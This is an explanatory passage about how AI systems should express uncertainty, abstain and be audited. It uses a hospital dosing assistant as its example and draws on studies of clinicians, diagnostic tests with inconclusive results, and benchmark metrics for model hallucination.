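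Clinicians may respond to a missing answer by doing too little. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure. Acute respiratory failure has three common causes, which are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD. A patient can have more than one of these, and each has its own treatment. Each clinician chose treatments for three patients without AI and then for six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers the conditions for which the system had a prediction to withhold.

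| | No AI | Wrong prediction on screen | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Out of 1,000 needed treatments, clinicians would miss 310 on their own and 420 after the message, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read it as "no diagnosis", or that the predictions left on the screen drew attention away from the missing one. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but these groups were too small for a firm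 comparison. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

The hospital graded its pharmacist on questions she answered without seeing the assistant's drafts. She may do worse when the same questions arrive with a note that the assistant has deferred, so the hospital should also grade her on some questions with that note.

### A middle category or a strength for each score

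If people misread a middle category, laboratories could drop it and report how strongly each score points towards disease. Critics proposed this when Coste and Pouchot published the grey zone method in 2003. They objected that a third or more of results could fall in the grey zone in Coste and Pouchot's own examples, and that a single label hides the differences between those patients. They also argued that doctors already consider how high or low a result is, and that neat boundaries could give inexperienced doctors false security.

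The critics preferred to report a likelihood ratio for each range of scores. Their example was an ECG during exercise. Before the test, an elderly man with chest pain may be 50 times as likely to have coronary artery disease as a young woman with chest pain, say 50 percent compared with 1 percent. If both have a result that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, his probability rises to 80 percent and hers to about 4 percent. Calling both results "indeterminate" would hide that he probably has the disease and she almost certainly doesn't.

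Landsheer defends the middle category but provides further evidence for its critics. Fixing sensitivity and specificity at 95 percent would put 72 percent of the children tested for iron deficiency in that category, and Landsheer accepts that scores in such a large group can still be informative.

The best argument for reporting a category instead of a likelihood ratio is that a category can come with a rule, worked out in advance, for what to do next. With a likelihood ratio, the doctor has to estimate the patient's probability of disease before the test, update it, and compare the result with a treatment threshold that she may never have worked out. Landsheer treats an uncertain score as a signal to get better information or to wait and see how the disease develops. PSA screening with a single threshold reduced deaths but also led to unnecessary diagnoses and treatment, which Landsheer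 argues a range of uncertain scores could prevent.

In the biopsy experiment, an inconclusive PSA result made men more likely to want a biopsy, so the label alone could add to the overtreatment that Landsheer wants to prevent. The label is more likely to help if the report also includes instructions for the patient, such as to repeat the test on a given date.

An AI system can both store the exact score and show the user a recommended action. A likelihood ratio would be of little use to a nurse, because she doesn't know how often the assistant's drafts are right. A calibrated confidence score already accounts for that rate, so it is the better number to show her if it would improve her decisions.

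### Hedges, scores and missing answers

Hiding all doubt is risky because people who get an answer tend to stop doubting too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about obscure details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 3 percent. In another, access to the model raised average confidence from 30 to 76 percent and lowered the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent.

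Financial incentives helped only a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question, they declined to answer 41 percent of the questions without AI and 8 percent with it. The model was wrong by design, so the accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary assistants. But the drop in declined questions shows that a wrong AI answer can replace a user's own "I don't know". A team should count this as part of the harm when it sets the error penalty.

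A hedge in words can reduce this effect. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people, most of them helped by a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. When some of its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal versions, such as "There is uncertainty, but", had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. The hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so people couldn't use them to tell which were which. They benefited from being more skeptical in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong. With an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, the same skepticism would mostly make people reject correct answers.

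Numerical scores have worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar questions, again with half the AI answers wrong. People who saw a single uncertainty score with each answer got 62 percent right, compared with 66 percent for those who saw no score, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also less confident in their own answers. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI 73 percent of the time instead of 67. A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning made them search the web on 25 percent of questions instead of 34. None of the displays improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately didn't select for good scores, and such scores are often overconfident, so a score that the team has recalibrated might help more.

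In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people were more satisfied with false answers than with no answer, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. The 599 participants saw prepared replies to 18 general questions. Some replies were true and some were false, and most groups of participants also saw two or four that said "I am unable to answer that question". Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with these non-answers from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 in groups that saw two of them. In groups that saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

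Abstaining did not significantly change people's overall rating of the system, and it didn't make them trust its other answers more. A team that adjusts its threshold based on users' ratings of single replies could therefore end up with a model that guesses. People who strongly dislike uncertainty gave systems that abstained lower ratings, but they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A setting for "fewer missing answers" would probably appeal most to these users, who are also most at risk from wrong answers. The experiment didn't test whether suggesting a next step would make abstentions more acceptable.

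### The same caution on every answer

Many chatbots put the same warning under every answer instead of choosing when to express doubt. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this kind of warning in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or candies in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

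The reminder helped with the logic questions. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, those without the reminder switched to the model's answer 66 percent of the time when it was right and 56 percent when it was wrong. With the reminder, the figures were 71 and 44 percent. The reminder had no clear benefit on the jar task. Another group, who saw uncertain words highlighted, followed wrong advice less often on the logic questions. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, however, highlighting increased agreement. A team therefore can't assume that a display that worked on one task will work on the team's own task.

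Each person saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it. A nurse might see it fifty times a week. A caution on every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so it doesn't help her choose which answers to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 released answers are wrong. If every answer carries a caution, 5% of the cautions are justified. If the system instead puts a caution on only the 100 answers with the lowest scores, and 30 of those are wrong, 30% are justified. The 900 answers without a caution still contain 20 errors.

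### A poor and a good message for the same question

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant whether 80 mg is the right dose of enoxaparin for a patient with a blood clot. Enoxaparin is a blood thinner that the kidneys remove from the body, and the latest kidney test in the patient's record is four days old. The next dose is due at 8 pm. The assistant's confidence is below the threshold, and it could reply like this:

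> I'm not completely sure, but 80 mg is usually appropriate. AI can make mistakes, so please consult a healthcare professional.

This message gives a dose, so the nurse may use it, just as people used the wrong answers about films. Its second sentence could go under any answer, and the nurse is already a healthcare professional. She doesn't learn that the kidney test is old, which she could do something about. A better message has five parts.

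| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What is uncertain | I can't confirm the 80 mg dose of enoxaparin. I have not found that it is right or that it is wrong. |
| Why | The dose depends on kidney function, and the latest kidney test in the record is four days old. |
| What to do next | Call the ward pharmacist before giving the dose. Don't skip it without advice, because the patient is being treated for a clot. |
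| How soon | Call by 7 pm, so that the 8 pm dose is not late. |
| What would change the advice | If a new test shows a creatinine clearance below 30 mL per minute, the patient will probably need less enoxaparin per day. |

The second sentence of the message and the warning against skipping the dose are there because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study undertreated patients after a deferral. The message leaves out the confidence score because a nurse who reads "70 percent" still has to decide what to do.

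The pharmacist can use more detail, but seeing a wrong prediction made clinicians' decisions worse. The system could therefore start by showing her the question, the reason for the deferral and the kidney results. After she has chosen a dose, it could show her the assistant's draft and its calibrated score, so that she can look again if the draft differs from her choice.

Before using the message, the hospital should test it on nurses who did not help write it. It could show the poor version to 50 nurses and the good one to another 50, then ask them what they would do next. If 25 would call the pharmacist after the poor message and 40 after the good one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should also count how many would skip the dose, because a message that prevents wrong doses by causing missed ones may do as much harm. Nurses on a busy ward may act differently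 from how they say they would, so after launch the hospital should check how many of these calls reach the pharmacist before the dose is due.

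## Report and audit the cases left unanswered

Once the dosing assistant is in use, the hospital will want to know how often it is right. The easiest check is to grade the answers nurses saw and ignore the questions the assistant deferred or declined. Medical researchers often leave out inconclusive results in the same way, which can make a mediocre test look almost perfect.

### The missing third row

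Shinkins and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study of CT urography, a urinary tract scan that doctors use to look for bladder cancer. Of the 747 patients, five had scans that failed for technical reasons and 111 had inconclusive results. The table covers the 742 patients whose scans worked. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by a few patients.

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer | Share with cancer |
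|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 128 | 1 | 99% |
| Inconclusive | 12 | 99 | 11% |
| Negative | 8 | 494 | 2% |
| Total | 148 | 594 | 20% |

Without the inconclusive results in the middle row, the scan has a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of almost 100 percent, and 99 percent of positive results are correct. But patients with inconclusive scans still need an examination of the bladder through a rigid tube, as patients with positive scans do. Of the 240 patients with inconclusive or positive scans, only 58 percent have cancer. Leaving out the inconclusive results overstates the scan's accuracy about as much as counting all 111 of them as correct would.

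Reporting inconclusive results in the third row also helps the patients who receive them. An inconclusive scan lowers the probability of cancer from 20 to 11 percent, which a doctor can't learn from a study that left those patients out. Biswas recommends reporting the share of patients in each row and their risk of disease. Technical failures and their causes should be reported outside the table.

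Shinkins and colleagues collected reviews covering 1,156 studies of test accuracy and found that only 35 percent of the studies properly reported whether they had any inconclusive or missing results. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) reports that most studies exclude such results or use simple methods that bias the accuracy figures.

### Counting every unreadable scan as an error

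Research on CT angiography, a scan for narrowed arteries around the heart, shows how much can depend on this choice. Some of the scan's images are unreadable. *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013) reviewed 120 studies of the scan with 10,287 patients. Landsheer notes that 109 of the studies had unreadable results. Only 26 gave enough detail to fill in a table with a third row for those results.

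Schütz counted every unreadable scan in those 26 as an error: a missed case if the patient had a narrowed artery, and a false alarm if not. Counting them this way, which the EQUATOR Network calls the "worst-case scenario", lowered the scan's sensitivity from 98.2 to 92.7 percent, so the share of missed cases rose from about 2 to 7 percent.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that worst-case counting understates accuracy. They simulated studies of a test with true sensitivity of 70 percent and specificity of 90 percent, in which one result in ten was missing. Worst-case counting gave estimates about 12 percent too low for both, while leaving out the missing results gave nearly the right values. When they reanalyzed the 26 heart-scan studies, their own method gave a sensitivity of 98 percent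 and a specificity of 87.5 percent, compared with 91.7 and 76.2 percent under worst-case counting.

Their argument assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, unreadable scans would have been right as often as readable ones. That is doubtful here. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that unreadable results are especially common in vessels with calcium deposits, and these vessels may be harder to judge even when the image is readable.

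Both ways of counting are useful. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan needs to know how often it will give her a correct result, so she should count an unreadable scan as a failure. Once she has a clear result, other patients' unreadable scans don't make it less reliable, so she can leave them out. A table with a third row for unreadable scans lets her work out either figure.

The assumption behind Ma and colleagues' argument fails by design for a language model with a confidence threshold, because the system withholds drafts that are more likely than others to be wrong. Accuracy on the released answers is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the system would be if it answered everything.

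### Two models, three ways to score them

Most AI leaderboards give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. This amounts to worst-case counting, the opposite of the choice medical researchers make.

In September 2025, OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Both models are now old. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

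| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right (accuracy on all questions) | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy when answering | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, error penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

On overall accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. It is far behind on the other two measures. Ranking it first is justified only if a wrong answer does less than about 4 percent as much harm as a right answer does good.

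A model that answered one easy question and declined the rest would score 100 percent on accuracy when answering. This measure also doesn't show that both models score below zero with a penalty of 1, so they would have done better by declining every question. A report should therefore give the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, so that readers can calculate the score for whatever penalty suits their use.

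### What the "hallucination rate" leaves out

The "hallucination rate" from Artificial Analysis, which the first section used to compare how often models guess, does separate wrong answers from missing ones. It divides a model's wrong answers by the total of its wrong answers, partial answers and unattempted questions. By this formula, the rates on SimpleQA would be 33 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 99 percent for o4-mini.

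*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, late October 2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates don't show how many questions a model can answer. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to an error penalty of 1. Combining the two measures shows roughly what happens to 100 questions (the first row adds up to 99 because of rounding).

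| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher net score than Gemini 4 Argon, even though its hallucination rate is about 12 times as high. Of the three models, Claude Opus 5.5 scores best if the error penalty is below about 0.6, Gemini 4 Carbon from there to roughly 4, and Gemini 4 Argon above that. At the dosing assistant's penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Argon would earn about 29 points per 100 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 would lose about 90.

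A model can also lower its hallucination rate by withholding correct answers. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50 percent. If it then declines 30 of the questions it used to get right, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate falls to 20 out of 70, or 29 percent. On an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, while Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy.

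The rate can even rise while errors become rarer. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, its rate is 50 percent. If its successor gets 65 right and 21 wrong, the rate is 60 percent. The increase from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore does not by itself show that the newer model gives more wrong answers.

OpenAI argued in 2025 that adding a few tests that reward caution would not be enough, and that the main scoreboards had to stop rewarding guesses. This change has happened to a small extent. Avoiding wrong guesses on this test now counts for 5 percent of Artificial Analysis's main index of model ability, and accuracy on it counts for 10 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

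### Check coverage and errors for each group

A good average can hide worse answers for one group, as with the Māori drafts earlier, and abstaining can widen the gap. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. When their models withheld low-confidence predictions, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups could widen, and in some groups accuracy fell. The problem was worst when a model relied on a misleading shortcut, such as recognizing a water bird by the water behind it. Such a model can confidently misclassify a duck on a lawn. Jones and colleagues studied classifiers, not chatbots, so their results are a reason to look for such gaps in chatbots but don't show how large they will be.

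With invented numbers, the hospital's assistant might do the following on 1,000 questions about adults and 1,000 about children:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 200 |
| Answers released | 800 | 800 |
| Released answers that are wrong | 16 (2%) | 120 (15%) |
| Correct drafts withheld | 116 | 120 |

Released answers about children are 7.5 times as likely to be wrong as those about adults. A team would miss this if it looked only at coverage, which is 80 percent in both groups, and the number of correct drafts withheld, which is about the same in each. Drafts about children were twice as likely to be wrong as drafts about adults, and the confidence score caught only 80 of the 200 wrong drafts about children, compared with 84 of the 100 about adults.

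The hospital could raise the cut-off for children until the error rates match, but children's nurses would then get fewer answers. Alzheimer's blood tests involve a similar trade-off, since they give more intermediate results in older patients. The harm from fewer answers depends on how quickly a pharmacist can respond instead. Children lose little if that takes minutes, but a longer wait would replace wrong doses with late ones. A confidence score that works better on questions about children would reduce both wrong and late doses.

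The team therefore has to measure coverage and errors for each group, and it needs enough graded answers to do so. If it grades 100 released answers in each of two groups and finds 2 errors in one and 5 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it grades 600 in each group and finds 12 and 30 errors, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.005). If only 5 percent of questions are about children, a random sample of 600 answers will include about 30 answers to those questions, so the team should sample the groups separately. A team that compares many groups will also find some large differences by chance and should confirm each one on new answers.

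*Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (Haase, Schlattmann and colleagues, 2019) pooled data on individual patients to study the heart scan in clinically important subgroups. A hospital can also study subgroups in its logs if it records which group each question concerned.

### A monthly audit

Suppose the dosing assistant gets 1,000 questions a day, releases 700 answers, sends 120 drafts to a pharmacist and declines 180 questions. If the hospital could grade every draft, its own table with a third row might look like this:

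| | Draft right | Draft wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 691 | 9 | 98.7% |
| Deferred | 103 | 17 | 86% |
| Declined | 96 | 84 | 53% |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 89% |

Grading everything would take too long, so the team estimates these numbers from samples. The software has to save every draft, including those no nurse saw. Each month, the team could pick 300 released, 100 deferred and 100 declined drafts at random and mix them so that the graders don't know which ones the assistant withheld. The sample of released answers is the largest because errors are rarest there. Even so, it would contain only about four errors, so the team should combine the results from several months.

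The declined sample shows roughly how many correct answers the assistant withholds. If 53 of the 100 drafts are right, about 2,900 of the month's 5,400 declined questions had correct drafts, though the true number is probably between 2,300 and 3,400. With an error penalty of 9, releasing the declined drafts would be worthwhile only if more than 90 percent of them were right, so this result does not justify lowering the cut-off. The team should look for smaller sets of declined questions where more than 90 percent of the drafts are right. If 96 percent of the declined drafts about antibiotics are right, for example, the confidence score is too low for antibiotics and needs recalibrating.

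Some declined questions have no correct answer, and others omit a fact needed to answer them, such as the patient's weight. In these cases, the grader should judge whether the assistant gave the right reason for declining or asked for the missing fact. Counting these questions as withheld answers would make the assistant look too cautious.

The team also has to find out what happened to the deferred questions. Suppose pharmacists answer 100 of the day's 120 deferred questions before the dose is due, and 95 of those answers are right. The success rate is 79 percent, because 95 of the 120 questions got a correct answer in time. Reporting 95 percent would leave out the 20 nurses who got no answer in time, which repeats the mistake of dropping the inconclusive scans.

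Where possible, the team should follow these cases to their outcome. For example, *Non-diagnostic Results of Percutaneous Transthoracic Needle Biopsy* pooled data on how many patients turned out to have cancer after a needle biopsy through the chest wall gave a non-diagnostic sample. Similarly, the hospital can look up which dose each patient received and when. A nurse may have given the doubtful dose without calling the pharmacist, and the assistant's log would still show a successful deferral.

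### Repeat the audit when the model changes

A monthly audit can come too late after a model update. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. By November the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent. The firm revised its questions in October, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50 percent on the new set, so the revision can't explain much of the rise to 59 percent.

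An update can improve a model overall but make it worse at something that matters to a particular team. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the firm's main index but lost 14 points on one coding test because it omitted key facts from its answers more often than its predecessor did.

Before switching models, the hospital should run both versions on the same 500 graded questions with the same filter and examine the questions where the outcome changed. Suppose the new version releases 12 wrong answers that the old one avoided, and avoids 3 that the old one released. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven (p = 0.035), so the hospital should keep the old version until it has recalibrated the score and tested the cut-offs again. If the threshold is in the prompt, the hospital should also retest whether the model follows it.

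The question set needs updating too. In October, Artificial Analysis dropped the questions it had already made public, along with the easy ones. Each month, the hospital can replace some of its own questions with newly graded ones from the audit that it hasn't used to set the cut-offs.
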